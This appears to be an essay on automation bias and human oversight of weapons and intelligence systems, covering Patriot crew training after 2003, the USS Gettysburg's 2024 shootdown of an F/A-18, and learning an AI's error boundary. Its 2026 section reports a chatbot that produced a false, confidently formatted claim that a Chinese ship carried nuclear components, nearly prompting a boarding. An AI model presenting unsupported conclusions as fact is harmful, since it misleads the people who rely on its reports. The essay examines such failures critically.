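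Hawley and colleagues cited an estimate that a novice in any complex activity needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, about two years of full-time work, to become an entry-level expert. Other researchers put the figure at 10,000 hours. An American officer could qualify to make firing decisions at a Patriot battery after about eight months, and an enlisted soldier could qualify as that officer's assistant after about nine. Israeli Patriot officers needed at least 31 months of training and unit experience, and American air traffic controllers who handle aircraft between airports needed 28 to 40 months. Hawley and colleagues did not claim that either of these longer programmes was the right length. Their comparison shows that the Army's courses were unusually short, but it does not include mistakes made after training, so it cannot show how many errors longer courses would prevent.

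### Weapon Safe

The Army later gave Patriot units a control for holding fire, called Weapon Safe, so they no longer had to put their launchers in standby. Hawley writes in Armed Forces Journal that operators using it must explicitly consent before the system engages a track. He describes it as a step back from fully automated engagement.

With Weapon Safe on, the order that led to the loss of the F/A-18 would probably not have launched anything, because the tactical director had meant only to prepare to fire. But the crew believed the false track was a missile and might have consented to engage it a few seconds later. Weapon Safe would have helped the Tornado even less, because the crew that shot it down thought a missile was coming at them. It helps prevent launches that operators do not intend, but it gives them no new evidence about whether a track is real.

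Consent also takes time, and Hawley accepts that operators who stay too closely involved in each engagement could be overwhelmed in an attack by large numbers of ballistic missiles. The Army made other changes to the chain of decisions to add more oversight of engagements. In 2017 the Air Force still held the authority to approve Patriot shots.

Hawley's team was mildly surprised that the design changes created more training work. Each change altered how crews should use the system, so crews needed new training.

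### Querying the computer and rehearsing 2003

In Hawley's view, perhaps the most important change was that the Army accepted that Patriot was sometimes wrong. Instructors began encouraging trainees to question the computer's classification of a track and showed them how to confirm or refute it. An operator who knew the criteria for an anti-radiation missile could consider whether a friendly aircraft might also meet them. In the Tornado's case, a query alone might only have shown the Patriot crew again that the track was descending and had not answered the battery's signal. Knowing that the criteria were broad enough to include an aircraft coming in to land would have helped them more, if someone had thought of this in the minute available.

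Instructors also added incidents like those of 2003 to the training. Hawley and colleagues had warned in 2006 that this would not be enough, because the two shootdowns were examples of a much wider class of anomalies and later wars would produce others. Drawing on the work of Jens Rasmussen, a researcher on human error, they pointed out that once a surprise enters the syllabus, crews come to treat it as one more isolated fault with a known answer. Trainees also start to recognise a scenario after about three uses and tailor their responses to it. Instructors cannot simulate a fault that nobody has discovered. Perrow had made a similar complaint about drills for nuclear operators.

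The team wanted trainees to face varied and ambiguous scenarios, make mistakes, and then learn from an instructor why a decision had been right or wrong. This would take more time and more skilled instructors than adding a few incidents to an existing course. In 2017 Hawley wrote that the Army had made most of the changes by adding to older courses and had not substantially lengthened its training.

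### The deliberate-practice demonstration

The laboratory got one chance to demonstrate its approach, with the Army's Air Defense School. The demonstration was based on deliberate practice, in which learners work on particular skills for a long time under a coach who gives them frequent feedback. According to Hawley and colleagues, much of the unit training the team had observed was closer to free play. Crews worked through a scenario without close supervision, and nobody explained their mistakes to them. Staff at a facility for advanced Patriot training often found that visiting crews needed extensive remedial work before they could use the facility.

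For the demonstration, the team assembled training equipment and prototype lessons and recruited soldiers expert at the job as instructors. The participants came from an operational Patriot unit. The team wanted to find out what training for expertise would look like, how well it would work and how people would receive it. In Armed Forces Journal, Hawley reports positive results on each. He does not say how many soldiers took part, how long the training lasted or what they scored, and he mentions no comparison group. His account is good evidence that the Army could run such a course, but weak evidence that soldiers who took it would be any quicker to spot a false track.

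The air defence community later warmed to the equipment, and units could acquire it. There was little follow-up on the coaching, which the team considered the most important part of the reform. Unlike equipment, which an army can buy once, coaching requires a steady supply of experts, and Patriot units were losing theirs. Hawley found very high turnover in the units. Two wars and ordinary changes of post accounted for some of it, but much of it came from the Army's normal personnel system, which moved soldiers on before they had become fully competent. Hawley and colleagues suggested a model from Army aviation, where warrant officers remain expert pilots throughout their careers. In 2017 Hawley reported that Patriot operators still did not stay in air-battle jobs long enough to become truly proficient.

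### Later tests and training

From autumn 2005 to summer 2006, a Patriot unit trained for an operational test of new software that the Army had developed to correct many of the faults that appeared in 2003. Hawley and Mares observed that the unit was completing its training events but individuals and crews were not meeting their performance objectives. After a later test, J. Michael Gilmore, the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation, concluded that Patriot was growing more complex and required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. Hawley quotes this finding in Armed Forces Journal. The upgrades were therefore increasing what crews had to know while their courses stayed about the same length.

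Hawley wrote in 2017 that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of Patriot software. They were especially common when a test departed from its script and operators met situations they had not seen or trained for. His team had predicted this pattern for crews who had rehearsed a few known surprises. He gives no rate, so it is unclear whether crews made fewer such errors than before the reforms.

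Cobb, Brent and colleagues (2014), in *An Alternative Front End Analysis Strategy for Complex Systems*, found that Patriot training still concentrated on individual tasks. Their study for the Army Research Institute traced this to how the Army decides what to teach. Analysts break a mission into jobs, the jobs into tasks, and the tasks into steps, and they tend to lose the connections between tasks, which are the subject of Perrow's argument about interactive complexity.

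The same institute later developed a computer-based course for new Patriot officers and their assistants, described in *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, 2017). It took them through an imaginary air defence mission in the southeastern United States, built around events that Patriot experts said force a crew to make a decision. Soldiers from a brigade at Fort Bragg in North Carolina tried the course and rated their own skills before and after it. Their ratings showed statistically significant improvement in six of 11 areas, but self-ratings are a poor guide to whether soldiers would catch a false track. The designers also used only unclassified material and did not simulate Patriot's sensitive capabilities and operations, so the course could teach soldiers to reason about an air battle but little about how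 Patriot itself goes wrong.

Many soldiers thought that crews most needed to understand how the system works. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators and asked them to rank eight problems by how much each could harm a mission. In the 26 rankings they analysed, an incomplete understanding of the system came first, with an average score of 6.9 out of 8. This category included not knowing the system's limitations or how operators' own actions affect it.

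Automation bias, which was central to the laboratory's diagnosis in 2004, came second from last with a score of 3.0. Crews may have become more sceptical after 2003, or people who trust a machine too much may not realise it. Warrant officers, the technical specialists, worried about automation bias more than others did. Drzymala and colleagues thought that soldiers who knew the system better might be more aware of the danger, but their groups were too small for a meaningful statistical comparison.

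The Army was meanwhile developing a new command system to connect Patriot with other radars and launchers in a single network. The network could give a battery some of the outside information that the crew in Kuwait lacked, but more connections also increase interactive complexity. Cobb and colleagues expected the network to make monitoring much harder, and soldiers would have to work with a mix of old and new equipment during a long transition.

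### Was training never tried, or is the job too hard?

Much of this history suggests that the Army never properly tried training. It changed what crews learned but gave them little more time to learn it, provided little coaching, and moved soldiers on too soon. Hawley took roughly this view in Armed Forces Journal, writing that it was generally known how to develop expertise and that the challenge was to apply that knowledge.

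By 2017 Hawley was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for someone supervising a nearly autonomous system, and he called reliable supervision, in many respects, "an unreasonable performance expectation". People find it very hard to stay alert through long, uneventful periods. When something does go wrong, they are slow to notice and to take back control because they have not been controlling the process themselves. Simulator practice helps least with extreme situations, which are hard to reproduce and are also when a skilled operator is most needed. He still wanted crews to train on "tough cases" and to learn from experience when to trust the system, but he now expected some mistakes anyway.

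Hawley and colleagues had raised similar doubts in 2006, when they wrote that even well-prepared operators might be unable to judge when to trust the automation and when to discount it. In *The Human Side of Automation*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) had also admitted that specialists did not understand the supervisor's role in air defence well, or how to prepare trainees for it. This weakens the claim that the Army simply failed to apply known methods, because a coach can correct a trainee only if someone has worked out what good performance looks like.

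Hawley counts air traffic control among the organisations that stay highly reliable in unpredictable conditions. Its controllers train for years, but they also direct the traffic themselves, which keeps them in practice, and, as Leveson's group pointed out, the distance between aircraft gives them time to correct mistakes. Patriot crews in automatic mode have neither advantage, so training them for as long would not necessarily make them as reliable.

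To settle the question, the Army would have to give crews years of coached practice and then test them, under realistic time limits, on faults they had never seen. According to Hawley, it had not adopted that kind of training by 2017. The shootdowns suggest that training would help with some failures much more than others. A well-practised director would probably have known what an order to ready the launchers would do, but training could not have given the crew that shot down the Tornado more time or better communications.

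Hawley argued that operators often need to understand how a system's algorithms determine what it does. Patriot's rules were written by hand, so instructors with access to them could teach them to crews. Instructors for a machine-learning system would have to rely mostly on a record of its past errors, which is of limited use if the next error is of a different kind.

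## The USS Gettysburg shootdown of 2024

The Army itself may have caused its difficulties with Patriot. The US Navy's Aegis combat system is very similar, but Navy doctrine gives people more of the work and authority. If well-prepared crews can keep control of an automated air-defence system anywhere, they should be able to on an Aegis ship.

### Aegis and Patriot compared

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compared how the Army runs Patriot with how the Navy runs Aegis. Both systems can identify tracks automatically, and both have semi-automatic and automatic modes. Because the systems work in much the same way, Kahn and colleagues attribute the differences in how people use them to the two organisations. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and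 they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. In a 1991 training manual, the Navy warned crews that their identification equipment might well be malfunctioning and told them that their training would never end.

The Navy's approach resembles what theorists of high-reliability organisations recommend. They argue, against Perrow, that an organisation can run very hazardous technologies for years with few accidents, provided its members train constantly, check one another's work and speak up when something looks wrong, whatever their rank. The premise, according to Kahn and colleagues, is that an organisation cannot change human nature but can change the conditions in which people work. Researchers first studied such organisations on aircraft carriers.

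The comparison is weaker evidence for the Navy's approach than it may seem. Much of it comes from manuals and doctrine, which describe what crews are supposed to do, and the accident record does not clearly favour the Navy. In 1988 the crew of the *Vincennes*, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues report that Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had struck another American warship the year before. Automation bias does not explain this accident, since the crew would have done better to rely on Aegis.

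In November 2024, Kahn and colleagues published their conclusion that neither service's approach was fail-safe. A month later, another Aegis cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, fired on two American aircraft.

### The night of 21 December

The cruiser USS *Gettysburg* was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier USS *Harry S. Truman* and its escorts. The group had come to the Red Sea to fight the Houthis, a Yemeni movement that was attacking ships with drones and missiles. The cruiser had the latest version of Aegis, according to the American Homefront Project (2025). The Navy released a heavily redacted report of its command investigation in December 2025.

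The *Gettysburg*'s crew had little practice working with the rest of the strike group. The cruiser operated with the other ships on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). Earlier, a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days. An official in the strike group told investigators that they had never had the chance to find out what didn't work and try something else.

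The *Gettysburg* reached the area on 18 December. Three days later the carrier launched its first strikes on Yemen, which nobody on the cruiser had helped plan. The sailors on duty in the cruiser's combat information center, the room from which the crew runs the ship in combat, did not understand when the aircraft would leave, how they would return or how the Houthis might respond.

Air Force Times gives a timeline, apparently in universal time, three hours behind local time in the Red Sea. The strikes began at about 5 p.m. From about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m., the *Gettysburg* lost Link 16, a data network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions and identities. The Houthis retaliated sooner than expected, and the strike group shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones. Commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships. The reassignment surprised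 the *Gettysburg*'s commander, Captain Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to voice concern.

As the aircraft returned, a new watch was taking over in the *Gettysburg*'s combat information center. The crew had reduced the main radar's coverage because the ship's helicopter was landing. The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system was malfunctioning, and an E-2D Hawkeye, a radar aircraft overhead, was having trouble with its radar. Some radio messages went unacknowledged, and the watch believed every friendly aircraft had already landed. When two F/A-18s approaching the carrier appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown", the watch mistook them for Houthi cruise missiles.

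At 11.25 p.m. the *Gettysburg* fired at the first F/A-18, which was equipped to refuel other aircraft. Its two crew members saw the missile rise and assumed it was meant for a drone. When it turned towards them, they ejected, and it destroyed the aircraft. The crew of a second F/A-18, about a minute behind them, saw the explosion and then another missile coming at them. The pilot used the afterburners to speed away, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. *Stress of Houthi Combat Was a Key Factor* (2025), a news report on the investigations, says the ship stopped the missile, but the aircrew said its motor had burned out. The ship also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

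These events fit Perrow's idea of interactive complexity well. A helicopter landing, which was unrelated to identifying jets, reduced radar coverage just as the jets were returning and other means of recognising them were failing. The case for tight coupling is weaker, because investigators concluded that people had enough time to prevent the shootdown.

### Failing links and software faults

The ship's equipment had been unreliable for weeks. Investigators found that Link 16 had become "noticeably degraded", with repeated outages in the days and hours before the shootdown. Sailors on watch described several intermittent faults in the IFF system. It displayed stale data, failed to show replies in the encrypted mode that friendly aircraft use, and did not match its data with tracks from the network through which ships and aircraft share radar data. Business Insider reports that early in the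 deployment the Navy had identified "significant degradation" in the cruiser's main system for coordinating with other units. The Aviationist adds that no mechanical failure contributed, which is hard to reconcile with the malfunctions it lists unless "mechanical" excludes electronics and software.

Navy officials told reporters that the IFF problem involved software and affected other Aegis ships. Some months earlier, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, had described software faults in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He wrote that three kinds of message tended to get stuck in the part of Aegis that handles identification: IFF replies, the position reports that aircraft send over Link 16, and reports from the ship's electronic-warfare operators. All three could have shown that the F/A-18 was friendly. According to Eyer, the Navy delivered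 the software with known faults and did not tell the ship about them.

Eyer relied on unnamed sources and wrote before the Navy released its findings. The officials' statements support his account of the IFF fault and of wider defects in Aegis, but they do not confirm that the Navy kept those defects from the crew. If it did, the watch could not have learned from the manuals, however carefully they read them, that a message could get stuck.

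No published account of the investigation attributes any part of the shootdown to a learned system. Engineers could find and correct the IFF fault, as they could with Patriot's criteria. The case is therefore evidence about what happens when a crew gets bad data, but it is little evidence about opacity in machine learning. Still, a learned system relying on the same broken links would have lacked the same information, and its users would have had another possible source of error to consider.

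### Confidence in the displays

The investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. The sailors who had just come on watch did not know that IFF had malfunctioned, according to The Washington Times (2025). Not knowing about that malfunction is different from not knowing how Aegis works or that IFF often fails. Several watch-standers told investigators that the ship often had trouble with IFF, and Navy training had been warning crews about such trouble since at least 1991.

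An aircraft that fails to answer an IFF query looks much the same to the operator as one whose answer the ship has failed to process. Even an operator who knew every rule in the computer could not have distinguished the two by the missing reply alone. The watch needed to know whether the equipment was working, and if the outgoing watch knew that IFF was down, it could have said so at the handover. TWZ reports that people had not properly passed information about the failures up the chain of command, so it may never have reached those who needed it.

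The way crews had learned to handle a missing reply also made the missing information more dangerous. Under the 1991 manual that Kahn and colleagues quote, crews were to have as many air units as possible look at a contact that did not answer and, if time was short, to assume it was an enemy. Eyer writes that ships under attack that night had to shoot down anything "not positively identified as friendly". Such a rule makes sense during a missile attack if IFF works, but it makes every friendly aircraft a possible target if IFF is broken. The Tornado's crew had faced the same danger in 2003, though the failed equipment was on their own aircraft.

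Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that investigators found people at several levels relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. That finding is fair, but this overreliance differed from the automation bias that Hawley found in Patriot crews. Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as a missile, whereas the *Gettysburg*'s crew saw an unknown contact on their screens and concluded for themselves that it was a missile. They trusted the display to be complete, assuming that a friendly aircraft would show up as friendly. They also believed that their own aircraft had landed, and they had been defending against real cruise missiles earlier that night, so a missile seemed a likely explanation for an unknown contact heading towards the carrier.

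Scepticism about automation may not protect a crew from this mistake. The usual advice is to question the computer's output, for instance when it identifies a track as hostile. Here the computer had not identified the track as hostile, and the crew would have had to question why it had not shown a friendly aircraft.

### Who had contrary information

According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, the investigators found that watch-standers across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident. They blamed a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for challenging a colleague or superior who seems to be making a mistake and persisting until the person responds. The Washington Times quotes their finding that "multiple data points" should have shown that the aircraft were friendly.

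The public findings do not say who on the cruiser had each piece of information, but Eyer gives some details. He writes that at least one operator received a correct IFF reply from the F/A-18. The crew then shut down a large part of the radar for the helicopter, and when they detected the aircraft again, someone marked it as an incoming missile. Another operator recognised the jet from the signals its radar emitted and apparently reported this by pressing a button, without speaking, and the report got stuck in the computer. A woman on the carrier said over the air-defence radio circuit that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully or often enough for anyone to act on it.

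If Eyer is right, the operators failed to speak up for different reasons. The one who pressed the button to make a report may have believed that it had gone through. Training people to speak up would help if it taught them to repeat important reports aloud, but this operator also had a false belief about the equipment. The operator with the IFF reply may not have known that the supposed missile was the same aircraft, because the ship had lost track of it in between. The woman on the carrier most clearly knew the answer and needed to be more insistent.

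Most of the others in the combat information center probably had no basis for challenging Hodges, because they saw the same display and held many of the same beliefs. Having several people check a track adds safety only if some of them have independent evidence, and the systems that should have supplied it on the *Gettysburg* were failing at the same time.

The strike group's staff also received contrary information. At 11.25 their legal adviser noticed signs that a track they had been treating as a cruise missile was a friendly aircraft. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that the battle watch captain, the officer supervising the fight for the admiral, did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. The investigators concluded that the admiral should have stopped the second shot.

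That last finding sets a demanding standard for the admiral. The *Gettysburg* fired both missiles within about a minute, so the staff would have had to understand the warning and get an order through almost at once. Most of the five-minute delay came after the second missile launched. The delay shows how confused the staff were and could have mattered for the third aircraft, but an order four minutes earlier might still have come too late for the second.

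The investigators said that watch-standers had trained in forceful backup and that the Navy had certified them in it. This weakens the case for the Navy's certification as an answer to Patriot's problems. Eyer argues that the certificate meant little. He says that the *Gettysburg*'s performance in pre-deployment training would once have counted as failing, and that the Navy sent the ship anyway because it had too few cruisers.

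A supporter of high-reliability theory could fairly reply that this strike group did not do what the theory recommends, since it had trained together too little and its members did not share plans or report faults. This resembles the argument that the Army never properly tried to train Patriot crews. But the theory is of little use to a commander if an organisation stops counting as highly reliable only after an accident. The seven days out of 45 are better evidence, because the Navy could have counted them before anyone fired. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the research organisation RAND, saw "a lot of brittleness" in the group's preparation and thought the Navy as a whole had asked for too much.

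### "Neither reasonable nor prudent"

The investigators concluded that, given the "totality of information available" to Hodges, his decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also found that he had little awareness of the situation, that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him, and that his team could not help him recover.

These findings are open to the hindsight objection that Perrow made on behalf of the operators at Three Mile Island. The investigators already knew that the contact was an F/A-18 when they put together the IFF reply, the flight plan, the condition of the links and the radio calls. Hodges had to act on what reached him, and he could not really use information that was on another operator's screen or in a message stuck in a computer. He had also just fought off real cruise missiles, so waiting for more evidence could have led to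 deaths.

The objection does not apply to part of the finding. TWZ quotes the investigators as saying that Hodges could have understood and mitigated both the equipment faults and his crew's weak proficiency. That criticism concerns the weeks before the shootdown, when nobody needed hindsight to see that IFF and Link 16 were unreliable. A captain with unreliable IFF has good reason to want a second source before he shoots at an unknown contact near his own carrier. The strength of the criticism depends on how much Hodges had been told about the faults, which is unclear from the public accounts. It would be considerably weaker if Eyer's claim about undisclosed software faults is true.

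The judgement on the shot itself is less convincing. It may well be right by the standard the investigators used, but that standard combines what Hodges knew with what other people should have told him. Under Navy custom a captain can be responsible for both, but only what he knew helps to explain why he thought firing was sensible.

Eyer had feared that the Navy would blame one "sacrificial captain" and leave the wider problems unaddressed. Hodges left the ship in January 2025. Air Force Times reported that the Navy relieved him, while The Washington Times reported that he had completed a standard two-year tour. The investigation spread the blame more widely than Eyer expected. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who signed off on it, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk from faulty equipment and weak proficiency in the strike group. He thought an accurate assessment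 would have led people to ask more questions and back one another up better.

The Navy says it has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and has begun 15 training initiatives. The software work should help with the faults engineers know of, but training will have to cover the ones they have not found. It will also need to get crews to check whether their identification equipment is working before they treat a missing reply as evidence.

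## The false AI-assisted report on a Chinese ship in 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, a learned system contributed to a near miss. The US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The claim came from a chatbot, a program that answers questions using a language model, which is a learned system trained on very large amounts of text. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. So far as the public record shows, no learned system was involved in the Patriot shootdowns or in the loss of the F/A-18 over the Red Sea.

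### The report and the boarding operation

Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*, which retells CNN's story, says that an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, or cargo list. The intelligence had come from US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and wrongly concluded that the cargo was nuclear-related. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

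The military made plans to intercept the ship. Officials looked into the report more closely only just before the operation was due to start, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026). They found that it had been produced with the help of AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the material on board. The military then called off the operation.

Nearly all of this comes from CNN's unnamed sources. Other outlets repeated CNN's story, so their articles do not independently confirm it.

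| Point | Basis |
|---|---|
| Members of Congress asked for investigations and a briefing | Confirmed by their letters |
| The military planned to intercept the ship | Four unnamed sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two unnamed sources |
| Military aircraft were in the air | Two unnamed sources |
| The report was "entirely false" | One unnamed source |
| What the ship was carrying | Unknown |
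| Which chatbot the analyst used, and whether the same tool wrote the report | Unknown |
| What made officials look again | Unknown |

Some retellings add more details. The Czech broadcaster ČT24 reported that marines were about to board, fighter jets were overhead, the cargo was bound for Iran and there were only minutes to spare. But NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China* notes that CNN did not say where the ship was going, and the other details do not appear in the accounts closest to CNN's wording.

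The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's questions. Within two days of the story's publication, Democratic senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The three senators lead their party on the Senate panels for intelligence, the armed services and defence spending. They asked that inspectors general, the departments' internal watchdogs, get unrestricted access to the case and to a strike that hit a school in Minab, Iran. The role of AI in that strike is disputed.

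The senators' letter is weak evidence that the incident happened as CNN described it. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that they cited "a public report" of an operation driven by "potential AI-hallucination" (false output that a model presents as fact) and added no details. They also wrote that Special Operations Command Pacific had distributed the false intelligence, while the press accounts say only that the information about the manifest came from there. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports that two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, mentioned the near miss in a letter asking President Trump for a briefing on AI chatbots by 11 November. Neither letter contains findings about what went wrong.

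CNN could not learn whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. Hegseth had promoted GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own platform, for research and formatting documents, but The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* says it is not clear that the analyst used it. ČT24 mentions speculation about Maven, a targeting system made by Palantir, but says there is no evidence for it. The chatbot drew on secret signals intelligence, so either it had access to classified files or the analyst gave them to it. A purpose-built model and a commercial one running on a classified network would fit that description equally well. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, a former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones.

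### What people in the chain could see

The analyst had both the intelligence about the manifest and the chatbot's answer, and so was in the best position to catch the mistake. It is unclear whether the chatbot listed its sources or whether the analyst opened them. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* adds that nobody has said which checks the report went through before it reached the operation's planners. Automation bias is therefore a likely but unconfirmed explanation. Several of CNN's sources said that younger analysts were more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny, and some officials said the technology was putting analysts under pressure to work faster. Neither remark was about this analyst in particular.

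People later in the chain saw less. Officers who received the report saw a finished document in the usual format, which Ynet says military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable. They apparently saw no notice that AI had helped to write it, since officials discovered this only when they looked into the report. The boarding party would have had its orders and whatever the planners told it about the cargo, so it could have found out that the claim was false only by carrying out the operation.

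The format mattered because readers of intelligence often have to judge a report without seeing the evidence behind it. They can look for vague wording, a missing source or a conclusion that does not follow from what precedes it. An analyst with thin evidence tends to leave such signs, because it is hard to write a precise and orderly account of something you have not worked out. A language model can write one however weak the evidence is. Producing a report in the standard format used to take work in which an analyst might notice a gap, although the format never proved that the report was true.

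Using AI a second time could also have made the first error harder to notice. If the chatbot's answer said the material was "possibly" nuclear-related, the AI might have dropped that word when rewriting the answer in the confident style of an official report. There is no public evidence that this happened. Investigators could check by comparing the chatbot's answer with the finished report, if both survive.

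American intelligence has been wrong about a Chinese ship's cargo without using AI, so the 2026 error might have happened without a chatbot too. In 1993 US officials insisted that the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, but an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. One of CNN's sources said that AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster", and in 2026 the tools reduced the work needed to get from a question to an official-looking report.

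Human oversight worked in that people found the error and nobody boarded the ship. But they found it only when aircraft were reportedly already in the air, after the report had got past the analyst and the officers who planned the operation. Without knowing what prompted the officials to look again, we can't say whether they would do so next time. Errors that somebody catches are also more likely to become public. One source told CNN that hallucinations had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community.

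Unlike the Patriot crews, the officials had time to reconsider, because a ship is slow, and they could go back to the intelligence that the report was based on. They only needed to see that the evidence did not support the chatbot's answer, as in Wood and Rebera's example of the unarmed person flagged as a threat, and did not have to work out why the chatbot had made its mistake.

The senators wrote that strong professional standards "should ensure that no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No standard can guarantee that, just as none could guarantee reports free of human errors before. It would be more practical to require analysts to mark what AI contributed and link each claim to its source document, so that a reader could check the claim about the cargo in minutes. Officials quoted in Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* said that there is no single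 standard for checking information that AI produces, and that different parts of the government use different tools under different rules.

### What users of a learned system lack

Unlike Patriot trainees, an analyst who uses a chatbot has no written criteria to study. Numerical weights determine the chatbot's answers, and none of them is a rule about what counts as nuclear material.

Engineers also usually can't tell an analyst who suspects a mistake why the system gave its answer, because such systems are usually opaque to their makers too. But if the system kept a log, engineers can see what the analyst asked, which documents the chatbot retrieved and which version of the model was running. They might find that the chatbot repeated an error in one of the documents, or that every document was right and the model introduced the error. FedScoop reports that the National Archives has told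 agencies to keep AI inputs and results as records when they rely on them in making decisions. It is not publicly known whether anyone did so in this case.

Users also cannot count on a learned system to behave the same way after an update. Patriot crews needed retraining after changes to their system too, but engineers who edit a rule can tell crews which one. Retraining a language model alters many of its weights at once, so developers can publish new test scores but cannot list every question the model will now answer differently.

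Developers have tried to make up for some of this with displays that explain an output. Users can also learn from experience where a system tends to fail, without an explanation. The line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong is called its error boundary. An analyst might notice, for example, that a chatbot summarises manifests well but confuses industrial chemicals with similar names. This mental model is useful even though it doesn't include how the chatbot works.

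### How people learn an error boundary

Gagan Bansal, Besmira Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this kind of learning in *Beyond Accuracy*, using a game in which people hired online decided whether objects on an imaginary production line were defective. An AI assistant recommended an answer for each object. Players could accept it or work out the answer themselves, which always gave the correct result but earned nothing. Accepting a correct recommendation earned a small sum, and accepting a wrong one cost several times as much. Players therefore did best if they accepted the assistant's advice except on the objects it got wrong.

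The researchers controlled when the assistant made errors. In a simple version, it might fail on every object with a certain colour and shape. Players got better with practice, but they did worse when the errors depended on a combination of more features, when the objects had more features to keep track of, and when the assistant failed on only some of the objects of a given kind. So two assistants with the same accuracy could differ quite a lot in how useful they were to the people using them.

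Learning when to trust the AI was easier in the game than it would be in intelligence work. Players found out immediately whether a recommendation was right, and they saw many similar objects in a row. An analyst who asks a chatbot about a cargo may never learn what was on board. Manifests also differ in far more ways than the game's objects, and the analyst doesn't know in advance which differences matter. The results are good evidence that people who get feedback can quickly learn a simple boundary between an AI's right and wrong answers, but they also give reason to doubt that analysts will learn a chatbot's boundary just by using it every day.

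### When a reviewer adds errors

A careful human reviewer can make a system's results worse. Suppose that a system gives 1,000 yes-or-no outputs, of which 50 are wrong, and a reviewer checks them all and reverses those that seem mistaken. The reviewer catches 60 per cent of the wrong outputs, which leaves 20 errors, but also overturns 5 per cent of the 950 right ones, which adds 47.5 errors on average. The total rises from 50 errors to 67.5.

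In general, if the reviewer catches a share *c* of the wrong outputs and overturns a share *f* of the right ones, the number of errors after the review is

50 × (1 − *c*) + 950 × *f*.

This is less than 50 only if 950 × *f* is less than 50 × *c*, so *c* must be more than 19 times *f*. A reviewer who catches 60 per cent of the errors can overturn only about 3 per cent of the correct outputs before the result reaches 50.

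The requirement gets stricter as the system improves, because the reviewer has fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to wrongly change. Only the system varies in the table; the reviewer is the same throughout.

| Wrong outputs in 1,000 before review | Errors after review | *c* must be more than |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 | 4 times *f* |
| 100 | 85 | 9 times *f* |
| 50 | 67.5 | 19 times *f* |
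| 10 | 53.5 | 99 times *f* |

A real reviewer's rates would probably not stay fixed like this. Someone who knows that a system is very accurate will tend to overturn its answers less often, and so will overturn fewer right answers but accept more wrong ones.

The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad and assumes that the reviewer has to answer yes or no. Neither was true of the ship. Boarding it by mistake could have led to a war, while letting a real shipment through could have helped a country build a nuclear weapon. An official who doubted the report could also ask for the underlying intelligence without declaring the report false. If the report had been right, asking would have caused some delay, but there was probably time for that with a ship at sea. A Patriot crew that believes a missile is a minute away is much closer to having to choose yes or no, as in the example.

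Review is more likely to help when the reviewer knows the error boundary and can concentrate on the outputs most likely to be wrong. Suppose 40 of the 50 errors fall among 100 outputs of a kind the reviewer has learned to distrust, such as those about chemicals with similar names. The reviewer checks only these, with the same rates as before, and accepts the other 900. In the checked group, 16 of the 40 errors remain and the reviewer spoils 3 of the 60 right answers. The 10 errors elsewhere go through unchecked. The total is 29 errors, compared with 50 for the system alone and 67.5 when the same person reviewed everything.

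### Updates that raise accuracy and hurt the team

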